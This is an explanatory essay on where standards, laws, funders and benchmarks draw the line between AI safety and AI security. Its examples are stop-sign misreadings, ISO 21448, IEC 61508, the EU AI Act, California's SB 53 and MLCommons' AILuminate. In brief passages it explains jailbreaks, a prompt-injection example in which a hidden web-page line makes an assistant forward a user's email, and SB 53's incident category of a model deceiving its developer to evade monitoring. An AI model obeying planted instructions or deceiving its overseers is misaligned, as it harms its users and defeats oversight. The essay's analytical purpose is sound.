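# Where definitions of AI safety draw the line against deliberate attack

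## Safety, security and the ways learned systems fail

AI safety and AI security are overlapping fields of study and practice. Safety aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, while security aims to protect those systems from people who want to steal, corrupt or subvert them. Definitions differ on where one field ends and the other begins, especially when someone deliberately tries to make a system fail.

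Suppose a driverless car mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign and drives straight through a junction. Snow may have covered part of the sign. A vandal may have sprayed paint on it without thinking about driverless cars. Or someone may have worked out which pattern of stickers would fool the car's software and put them on the sign. The camera could record much the same image in all three cases, and the same crash could follow.

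The cause of a failure still determines which standard the car's engineers use. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), which proposes that Chinese stop using one word for both safety and security, sets out the division for road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers harm from limits in a system's performance when nothing in the car has broken, so it applies to the snow. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, so it applies to the attacker. Safety engineers must show that they have covered the hazards and know the failure rates, while security engineers must show that they have covered the threats and blocked the paths of attack. The vandal fits neither standard well, because the vandal meant to damage the sign but not to fool the car.

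### Two definitions older than AI

Safety engineers take their basic definition of safety from *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as ISO/IEC Guide 51. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, wrote the guide for people who draft standards and confirmed it as current in July 2025. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, which means injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. What is tolerable depends on society's current values, so a crash rate that people accept now may become unacceptable within a decade.

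The guide further divides the probability into exposure to a hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the stop sign example, these are how often cars meet snowy signs, how often a car then misreads one, and whether late braking can still prevent the collision.

Guide 51's definition of safety does not mention intent, so read literally it covers a pedestrian hurt because of stickers as fully as one hurt because of snow. Many people in AI add that condition, using "safety" to mean freedom from intolerable risk of unintended harm. Under the guide, people drafting standards should also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The guide's examples of users are children, the elderly and people with disabilities, which suggests that its drafters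 were thinking more of mishandling than of malice, though the wording does not rule out malice.

Security starts instead from three properties of information, which Zhao takes from the standard ISO/IEC 27000. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that it stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can access it when they need it. A thief who copies a car's driving logs breaches confidentiality, an intruder who edits its map breaches integrity, and someone who floods its network connection with traffic attacks availability.

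Safety and security use different terms. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk as the hazard's combined probability and severity. In security, a threat is an undesirable event that can affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Khlaaf adds that a threat can itself count as a type of hazard, so the two vocabularies overlap.

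### Did anyone mean it, and which way did the harm run?

People use two tests to tell the fields apart, often without noticing which one they are using.

The intent line assigns a harm to security if someone meant to cause it or to subvert the system, and to safety otherwise. It follows from the definitions in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), where AI safety is the avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes and AI security is resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Lin, Sun and Shroff illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver will notice random corruption. The checksum is useless against a person who rewrites the message, because that person can compute a new one to match. Detecting the forgery takes a code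 that depends on a secret key, even though noise might have produced the same altered text.

Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, points out that many ordinary accidents begin with a deliberate action that only hindsight shows to be wrong. Intending the action therefore cannot be what separates security from safety, though intending the outcome might be. By that test, if a vandal sprays a road sign and unintentionally causes a car to crash, the crash is a safety matter. Jore (2019), in *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety*, also finds intent insufficient, since it plays a part in safety research as well, and proposes to divide malicious from non-malicious acts. The vandal is harder to place under this division, because spraying the sign is malicious, but not towards the car. Practice does not always follow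 the theory either. The co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 crashed the aircraft deliberately, but investigators handled the crash as a safety event, which Karanikas finds strange.

The direction test separates safety from security by which way the harm runs, regardless of motive. According to Khlaaf, safety aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, and security aims to stop agents or conditions in the surroundings from harming the system. Zhao credits the same contrast to Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, and warns that it is not a complete definition. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, includes the direction in its definition of *safety* as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside".

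Whether work counts as safety or security depends on the test used. In AI, "red teaming" has come to mean probing a language model (a system trained to produce text) for harmful outputs. Khlaaf classes most of it as safety work because the testers explore what harm the model might do and don't measure how well it resists attack. Someone who classifies by intent could call the same work security if the testers were acting as attackers.

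Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, combined the two distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental. They then mapped the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications onto this framework, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. The easy cases are accidental harm from a system to its surroundings, which is safety under both distinctions, and malicious harm from the surroundings to the system, which is security under both.

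Suppose an attacker breaks into a car's software over the network and steers the car into a crowd. If intent separates security from safety, the whole episode is a security matter, because the attacker meant all of it. If the direction of harm separates them, the break-in is a security matter because it harms the system, while the collision is a safety matter because the system causes the harm. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe this chain in general terms in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, in which adversaries cause a security failure and the resulting damage in the outside world falls under safety.

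Lin and colleagues also use a hijacked car, and they call the crash a safety failure. This seems to conflict with a definition of safety as the avoidance of *unintended* harm, because the hijacker may have wanted the crash. Perhaps they mean unintended by the maker. The simpler explanation is that they have slipped from one test into the other. This is a natural slip, because people hurt by a machine tend to consider it unsafe regardless of who was steering.

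| Case | Intent test | Direction test |
|---|---|---|
| Snow hides a sign and the car hits a cyclist | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies the car's software | Security | Security |
| A hijacker steers the car into a crowd | Security | Security for the break-in, safety for the collision |
| A flood destroys the computers that guide the car | Safety | Security, on a literal reading |

The direction test would class the flood as a security incident, because Khlaaf's wording covers "conditions" as well as agents, and a flood is a condition in the surroundings that harms the system. Few people would report a flood that way. Karanikas raises a similar objection using the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, a safety event that began in the environment and then damaged the environment. So each test classifies at least one case in a way that its own users would probably reject.

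### The starting point in AI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gave much of machine learning its list of safety problems, drew the boundary by intent. It covers accidents, defined as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from a badly designed system. It sets out five research problems, including how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to finish faster, and how to stop it from disabling its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean.

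"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists security near the end, among related problems that also include privacy, fairness and abuse, and predicts fruitful overlap with all of them. A footnote separates security from abuse. Security concerns attacks against a legitimate learning system, as when a criminal tries to fool face recognition. Abuse concerns attacks carried out with a system that the adversary controls, as when a criminal trains one to break into websites. The paper therefore separates accidents from hostile acts by intent, and separates security from abuse by whether the learning system is the target of the attack or the means of it.

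### How learned systems fail

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers, and this affects how it fails. Khlaaf notes that hardware parts wear out or break at random, at rates engineers can measure. Conventional software fails systematically, meaning that a fault has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or something similar. Even the design of a learned system is a poor guide to its behaviour, because it determines only how the system learns, not what it learns. Engineers can follow every recommended procedure and still not know how the model will respond to an unfamiliar stop sign.

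Learned systems can fail without an attacker. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained or tested on. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes. That confidence makes the mistakes dangerous because it gives people no reason to step in.

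An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make a model fail, like the stop sign with stickers on it. Poisoning is deliberately corrupting training data to change what a model learns. For example, an attacker might slip wrongly labelled scans into a hospital's training data so that the finished model misses tumours.

Language models brought two more kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for bomb-making instructions framed as a scene in a play. Prompt injection places instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line telling an AI assistant to forward the user's email to a stranger. The user is typically the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt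 injection. Usage is loose, though. Lin and colleagues use "prompt injection" for attacks that get a model past its own safety filters, which would often be jailbreaks by these definitions.

The two tests also give different results for these newer failures. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which covers AI systems that take actions, gives prompt injection leading to unsafe actions as its example of a security failure that causes a safety harm. Jailbreaks are still disputed. Qi and colleagues report that some critics consider a jailbroken model's advice on bombs too naive to be of practical use, so it does little harm in the outside world. A security researcher can reply that refusal was a property the system was supposed to keep, and that someone broke it. They can both be right, because the critics are measuring the model's effect on the outside world,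 while the researcher is measuring the harm the attack did to the model.

"Robustness" is ambiguous in the same way. It means maintaining acceptable performance when inputs or conditions change, but sources differ on whether attacks count as such changes. Lin and colleagues place robustness to natural shifts under safety and adversarial robustness under security.

### Average-case and worst-case risk

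The difference between accident and attack also appears in how researchers measure failure. Average-case risk is the expected loss over the inputs that normally occur:

E[L(f(x))]

Here x is an input, such as a camera image of a sign. The model is f, and f(x) is its output, the sign it identifies. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse for that input. E is the expected value, an average over inputs in which common ones weigh more than rare ones. If the loss is 1 for a misreading and 0 for a correct reading, average-case risk is the error rate. If the loss reflects how badly people get hurt, the formula is one way of combining probability with severity, as Guide 51 requires.

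The average error rate depends on which inputs are normal, so a rate measured in July is a poor guide to the rate in January, even without an attacker. Amodei and colleagues write p₀ for the distribution of inputs in training and p\* for the distribution in use. An engineer who knows both can estimate the risk in use from old data by weighting each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that a snowy image counts for more if snow will be more common on the road. But the method assumes that the right answer for each input has not changed, which nobody can check without labelled data from the new setting, and the estimate becomes highly unstable when the two distributions differ greatly.

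Worst-case risk brings in an opponent:

E[max L(f(x+d))]

The new symbol d is a change to the input, and x+d is the altered input. For each x, the "max" term is the greatest loss that any permitted change can produce. The researcher has to state the permitted changes in advance, such as stickers covering no more than a tenth of the sign. The E outside still averages over ordinary inputs, so the imagined attacker can choose how to alter a sign but not which sign appears. If leaving the input alone is permitted, worst-case risk can never be lower than average-case risk.

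Worst-case risk can be far higher than average-case risk. A model that misreads one sign image in a thousand has an average-case risk of 0.001, but if some permitted sticker pattern would make it misread 400 of the same thousand, its worst-case risk is 0.4. Qi and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a failure that chance triggers once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the trigger. They consider accidental risks fairly stable once identified, apart from rare surprises, so their probability can be estimated. Attackers change their methods, so security work tends to prefer the worst case. Security work also starts from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. The set of permitted changes is the part of the threat model that can be written into a formula.

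Neither formula contains a term for intent. If the permitted changes include white patches over half of the sign, worst-case risk is an upper bound on the expected loss from such patches, whether a storm or a person put them there. If the permitted changes include only faint alterations to single pixels, worst-case risk does not bound the loss from patches, whatever their cause.

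## What standards, laws and public bodies exclude

Carmakers divide safety work among teams, so the standards they follow state fairly clearly which team handles which failures. Most AI documents are vaguer, and several use "safety" for problems that a car engineer would assign to the security team.

### Misuse, abuse and attack on the road

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), leaves malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software fault to an older series, ISO 26262. It covers what can go wrong without a malfunction, because the specification is incomplete or the equipment is not good enough for the situation. ISO calls both of these problems functional insufficiencies. Examples are a cruise control that follows too closely because its specification is incomplete, and a camera whose range is too short. ISO also lists a lack of robustness to variations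 in sensor input among the typical causes of trouble, and notes that such causes matter particularly for machine learning.

The standard describes harm as the result of a chain of events that starts when a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition, activates an insufficiency in the system. The car then behaves hazardously, and someone in its way gets hurt if nobody regains control in time. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever caused the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's poor perception.

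Reasonably foreseeable misuse is also in scope. Direct misuse can trigger the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway function in town and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the result worse or harder to control. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep while supervising a hands-free system and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt while the car is moving. Misuse can result from overconfidence in the system, but the definition excludes deliberate alterations of the system and "use of the system with the intention to cause harm".

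ISO 21448 also excludes "cybersecurity threats" outright, along with "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), defined feature abuse more narrowly, as intentionally altering how the system operates. For example, a driver might hang a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects hands on it. This looks like feature abuse under ISO 21448's 2022 wording, provided that the violation is "clear", but one could argue that it falls outside the 2019 definition because the software is running as before.

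ISO's table matching causes of hazardous events to standards does not cover everything the safety standard, ISO 21448, excludes. The table assigns any "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, and keeps weather, other road users and passive infrastructure under ISO 21448, but it has no row for feature abuse. The driver with the weight is therefore outside the safety standard but not clearly inside the security one, and a security engineer may well find it odd to treat a car's own driver as an intruder.

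### Three stop signs

ISO 21448 mentions neither graffiti nor adversarial stickers, so applying it to the driverless car at the junction takes some interpretation.

The snow-covered sign is easy to classify. Weather is explicitly listed among the vehicle's surroundings, so the snow is a triggering condition, and the car's inability to recognise a half-covered sign is an insufficiency of performance. If the engineers never specified what the car should do at a sign it cannot read, there is also an insufficiency of specification. ISO gives the similar example of a system that fails on an uncommon road sign because nobody included that sign in the specification.

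The sign with graffiti probably belongs in the same category. A sign is passive infrastructure, which ISO lists alongside weather. Feature abuse means violating the intended use of the car's system. The vandal acted deliberately but never used the car, so this was not feature abuse, and the vandal didn't exploit a vulnerability in the car either. The vandal may be hard to classify by motive, but the paint is a condition of the road, so a safety engineer who lists triggering conditions should include signs with graffiti and test the car on them.

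The sign with stickers designed to fool the classifier is out of scope because it is an attack on the car and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, though there is room for doubt. ISO's table refers to attacks on *vehicle security vulnerabilities*, and the person with the stickers has not broken into anything. The stickers work because the classifier perceives signs poorly, which is what the standard calls an insufficiency of performance. A security team used to looking for stolen keys and open network ports could reasonably consider this the perception team's problem, while the perception team could point to the exclusion.

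Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested such stickers on a real stop sign. The black and white stickers made a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. However, the researchers attacked a classifier on its own, not a complete vehicle. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, later tried attacks from the academic literature on commercial systems. Some worked every time against particular functions, but overall success was much lower than the earlier results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attacker has to disrupt more than a few frames.

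Eykholt and colleagues designed some of their sign alterations to look like ordinary vandalism. A vandalised sign and one altered as an attack could look much alike to a passer-by and cause the same classifier error, but only the error on the vandalised sign would count towards the maker's safety figures. ISO suggests acceptance criteria such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics, and validation targets such as an endurance run of a set length with no hazardous behaviour. Attacks that the maker has ruled out of scope would affect neither measure, so a car could meet both even if the right sticker fooled its classifier every time.

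However, the exclusion applies only to the trigger, so the safety team still has to deal with the weakness if ordinary dirt and paint already make the classifier misread signs. Fixing it may also stop some attackers. The exclusion leaves the widest gap for patterns that practically never occur unless somebody designs them.

ISO is revising the standard. A study of the working draft for a second edition began on 3 July 2026, and the registered scope repeats the 2022 edition's exclusions word for word. The committee could still change them, but nothing so far suggests that it plans to.

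### Extending the road standards to AI

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers more than ISO 21448, which concerns functions that need awareness of their situation. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance does not need that awareness, so it falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. The document deals mainly with machine learning and describes how to build an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the AI in a vehicle is acceptably safe.

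According to ISO, the document addresses undesired safety-related behaviour of the vehicle that results from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in its AI elements. Neither the scope nor any heading in the table of contents mentions attacks. However, "output insufficiency" doesn't specify a cause, so on its own the term would cover a misread stop sign whether the cause was snow or an attacker's stickers.

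But ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis out of ISO/PAS 8800 and assigns it to vehicle-level work under standards that include ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats. An engineer who follows the documents in order may therefore write safety requirements for a neural network from a list of hazards that never included attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 contains no instruction to leave attacks out, and the AI team may never have decided to do so.

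Something similar could happen with training data. ISO/PAS 8800 has a long chapter on data that covers safety analysis, verification and validation of datasets. These checks should catch some mislabelled road signs, whether the mislabelling was accidental or deliberate. They are less likely to catch a saboteur who knows what they look for.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects to revise it in its present form. On 7 October 2026 it instead registered projects for two full international standards in a new series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will supply definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will supply general requirements. Their shared scope replaces the three kinds of error with "AI errors", which could include errors that someone induced on purpose, depending on how the committee defines the term in Part 1. Work on that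 part has barely started.

### Plants and machines: attack enters the analysis, then leaves

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down an overheating reactor. Unlike ISO 21448, it does not exclude attackers at the outset. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the relevant clauses of the current edition. Engineers "shall" determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that such action is reasonably foreseeable, they "should" analyse the security threats, and if there are any, they "should" analyse the vulnerabilities and specify security requirements.

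The change of verb matters because in standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. The standard refers engineers to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance on these analyses. The standard itself sets no requirements for security policies or services.

The same chapter explains why a safety engineer cannot leave attackers to someone else. In a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, an intruder could create a hazard directly by letting in extra reactants. The intruder could instead make a known hazard more frequent, so that overheating that engineers expected once a year happens daily and the reactor wears out faster than the safety analysis assumed. Or the intruder could block the temperature sensors, so that the automatic shutdown never starts. In all these cases, the safety argument fails even though every component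 is as reliable as the engineers believed.

The chapter concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to protect against deliberate attack. Engineers have to consider the attacker, and the safety manual has to record any security measures taken. IEC 61511, its offshoot for process plants, is stricter and requires a security risk assessment and a design that can withstand the risks found. The chapter still concludes that both standards are too weak to remove the vulnerabilities that Chatham House, a British policy institute, recorded at nuclear plants in 2015, such as operators charging their phones from USB ports in the control room.

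A third edition is close. Voting on its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, but that part was still listed as in development afterwards. It keeps the 2010 edition's arrangement. In the foreword to the 2025 draft, IEC states that security requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance for the rest.

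BSI, the British standards body, published a draft of the scope for comment with stronger wording. If an assessment finds that a cybersecurity risk is reasonably foreseeable, it is "essential that measures be taken" in every relevant phase of the system's life. IEC's 2026 summary of the scope has no such sentence. Even the draft excluded the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from damaging functional safety. Under the draft, an engineer would therefore have to know about the risk of attack and ensure that someone took measures against it, but would need another standard to find out which measures to take.

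The BSI draft also covers AI only in part. It sorts AI software into classes by how far existing standards can be used to show that the software is safe enough. IEC 61508 applies directly to Class I software, and applies to Class II with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, the scope mentions only the hardware that the software runs on. The standard therefore largely excludes the AI whose behaviour is hardest to vouch for, whether or not an attacker is involved.

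IEC has written separate guidance on how safety and security teams should coordinate. *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* has a chapter on malevolent and unauthorised actions, where reasonably foreseeable misuse is labelled "safety" and the prevention of malevolent action has its own heading. For machinery, *Security aspects related to functional safety of safety-related control systems* (2023) focuses on intentional malicious actions. It excludes intentional manipulation of hardware, such as rewiring, and foreseeable misuse, such as physically bypassing a control.

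There is a sensible reason for that omission, even in a document about deliberate acts. Workers have long jammed guards open to get a job done faster, and under machine safety standards such as ISO 14119, on interlocks, designers already have to make this difficult. Safety engineers have therefore dealt with some deliberate interference for decades, and they tend to treat it as their responsibility when it comes from an employee in a hurry.

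### Documents that cover both sides

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. It mentions adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models and training data under security.

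Like Guide 51's definition, NIST's has no condition about intent. A car that runs a stop sign because of stickers on the sign is unsafe in NIST's sense if the defined conditions include doctored signs. The stickers are also a security concern. The framework puts robustness under another characteristic, "valid and reliable", and links it to resilience, which also covers adversarial use. An organisation that works through the whole list will consider the doctored sign under several characteristics, which is perhaps untidy but makes the problem difficult to miss.

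NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) covers only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify them by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This excludes natural causes of failure, such as snow, because they have no goals. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or extract private information. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. A jailbreak therefore counts as an attack, although AI developers usually discuss the kind of harm people fear from it, such as usable instructions for a weapon, under safety.

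The European Union's AI Act (2024) separates faults from deliberate attacks within Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, as well as systems that keep learning after sale and whose biased outputs could feed back into their own training. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, outputs or performance, and it names data poisoning, poisoned components and adversarial examples.

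The Act leaves type-approved cars mostly to vehicle legislation, but by analogy the snow and the graffiti would fall under paragraph 4 and the stickers under paragraph 5. For the products that Article 15 does cover, the provider owes both duties, so it cannot excuse a failure by showing that it falls under the other paragraph. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may still cause difficulty, because it fits a stranger who hides instructions in a web page better than it fits a paying customer who uses prompts to get around a system's safeguards.

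As passed, the Act applied these duties to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 at the latest for the products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to those dates in May 2026.

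Committees separate paragraphs 4 and 5 again when turning them into technical standards. *Artificial intelligence*, the draft European standard prEN 18282, covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI and repeats paragraph 5's list of attacks almost verbatim. A separate project covers robustness. A company will therefore find its two duties side by side in the law but have to look up how to meet them in two places, quite possibly with two different teams.

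Some health and safety requirements in the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Under a rule headed "Protection against corruption", makers must protect critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption", and the machine must record evidence of interventions in that software, legitimate or not. A related rule requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. These rules apply from 20 January 2027.

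This comes close to sorting by the direction of harm. The regulation protects people from the machine, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a power cut damaged a file or an intruder edited it. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a doctored object placed in front of a robot's camera. The object corrupts no software or stored data, so it would have to fall under the rule on malicious attempts, and lawyers could argue about how foreseeable such an attempt was.

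### Funders, institutes and expert reports

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, started a research programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It funded work on learned systems that researchers could show with high confidence to be safe, but excluded work on securing those systems "against adversaries". A proposal on how a self-driving car handles signs it has never seen would have been eligible, but one on signs that somebody had doctored would not, at least if the author described it that way. The foundation funded security research through a separate programme, but the exclusion still gave applicants a reason to present their work as being about chance events rather than attacks.

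The British government used "safety" much more broadly in the same year. As Zhao recounts, it announced the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental". The institute's planned evaluations covered help with weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control over AI. If intent is what separates security from safety, much of the institute's work was security work from the beginning.

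On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Zhao notes that the abbreviation, AISI, stayed the same while the announcement put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of the institute's mission. The government gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of risks, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change therefore excluded part of the social side of safety, while the new name emphasised deliberate harm, which the old definition had already included.

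Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (February 2025) reported that experts agreed that security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and poisoning, but defined safety loosely. Some meant that a system works reliably, as when a driverless car stops at a red light. Others included deepfakes, bias and jailbreaks. Chris Sestito, who heads the AI security company HiddenLayer, counted keeping nuclear secrets out of models as safety. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which organises hackers to find security flaws, said that some of the British institute's safety work, such as preventing AI from producing images of child abuse, appeared to be continuing. Others have since drawn broader conclusions from the institute's change of name, some for keeping the two fields apart and some against.

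The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, also treats deliberate harm as a safety issue. The glossary of the first full edition, from January 2025, describes a safe AI system as one that avoids harmful outputs, such as giving users dangerous information or "being used for nefarious purposes". It describes a secure system as one that resists technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of its code. Both the 2025 and February 2026 editions sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

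These definitions roughly separate safety from security by the direction of harm, so a criminal using a model to plan an attack is a safety problem, while a spy copying the model is a security problem. A jailbreak seems to fit both definitions, and the glossary gives no rule for which should take priority.

### When theft of a model is a "safety incident"

Two American states go further and include attacks on a model in their legal definitions of a safety incident. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

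The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), if it results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which includes any risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

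SB 53's clause on theft and tampering counts either one as a critical safety incident only if it leads to physical harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and simply kept them on a server, the developer would have nothing to report under that clause. The deception clause, by contrast, can apply before anyone is hurt. SB 53 addresses harmless theft elsewhere, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer.

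Poisoning is harder to classify because it changes the weights through a training run that the developer authorised. A court may one day have to decide whether this is an unauthorised modification of the weights.

New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted theft, malicious use, unauthorised access and inadvertent release of a model's weights as safety incidents, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses the Californian term "critical safety incident" and gives developers 72 hours to report one, a shorter deadline than California's. It drops the earlier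 definition, under which a theft could have been reportable before it caused any harm.

The documents differ as much in where they leave the excluded matter as in what they exclude.

| Document or body | Covers | Leaves out | Where the excluded part goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance or specification, weather, foreseeable misuse | Cybersecurity threats, feature abuse | ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks; no standard named for feature abuse |
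| ISO/PAS 8800 | Unsafe vehicle behaviour due to errors in AI | Hazard analysis; its scope does not mention attacks | Vehicle-level standards, including ISO 21448 |
| IEC 61508 | Hazards, including those from foreseeable attack | Most protective measures against attack | IEC 62443 |
| NIST framework | Safety and security, as separate characteristics | Neither | Not applicable |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks on AI, including jailbreaks | Failures without an attacker | The NIST framework covers them |
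| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Errors and faults (paragraph 4), attacks (paragraph 5) | Neither | Separate technical standards for each |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Accidental and intentional corruption | Neither | Not applicable |
| US National Science Foundation programme, 2023 | Safety of learned systems | Securing them "against adversaries" | A separate programme for security research |
| UK AI Security Institute, since 2025 | Serious risks with security implications | A focus on bias and freedom of speech | No body named |
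| SB 53, incident reports | Theft or tampering that causes death or injury | Theft or tampering that injures nobody | The developer's published framework |

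## What safety tests and bug reporting schemes exclude

A standard can list its exclusions in a scope clause. People who test a language model must decide what kind of user they imagine writing the prompts, and that decision can exclude just as much as a scope clause. A model tested only on questions from polite, honest users could pass without receiving a jailbreak.

### The users that AILuminate assumes

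AILuminate is a family of tests from MLCommons, a non-profit through which companies and universities develop shared AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the safety test, which covers twelve categories of hazard. Five can lead to physical harm: violent crime, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, suicide or self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five mostly cause other kinds of harm: non-violent crime, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice on matters such as health or law, are hazardous only in some settings.

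Testers send a chatbot one prompt at a time and use a group of AI models to check whether each reply breaks the rules. The official set has 12,000 prompts, a thousand per category. MLCommons keeps it secret so that developers cannot tune their models to it, but they can practise on a second set of the same size.

The judges assess the reply, not the prompt. A reply about bombs fails if it helps someone build one, whatever the user's reason for asking. Intent matters only in borderline cases. General information too vague to act on is normally acceptable, but not if the user has shown malicious intent.

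The prompt writers work from two imagined users, both "malicious or vulnerable". The naive user asks outright for something hazardous. The knowledgeable user understands a little about AI safeguards and puts the request in a misleading context. The test does not cover an expert who keeps adjusting an attack in response to the model's replies, a case Ghosh and colleagues leave to future versions.

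The safety set therefore contains mild adversarial prompts, since a misleading context meant to get a model past its refusal is a crude jailbreak. Toloka, a company that supplied prompts to MLCommons, describes three kinds of user: an everyday person with safe intentions, an inexperienced person who means harm, and a skilled malicious person trying to jailbreak the model. These don't match the two users in version 1.0, so Toloka may be describing another version or its own way of working.

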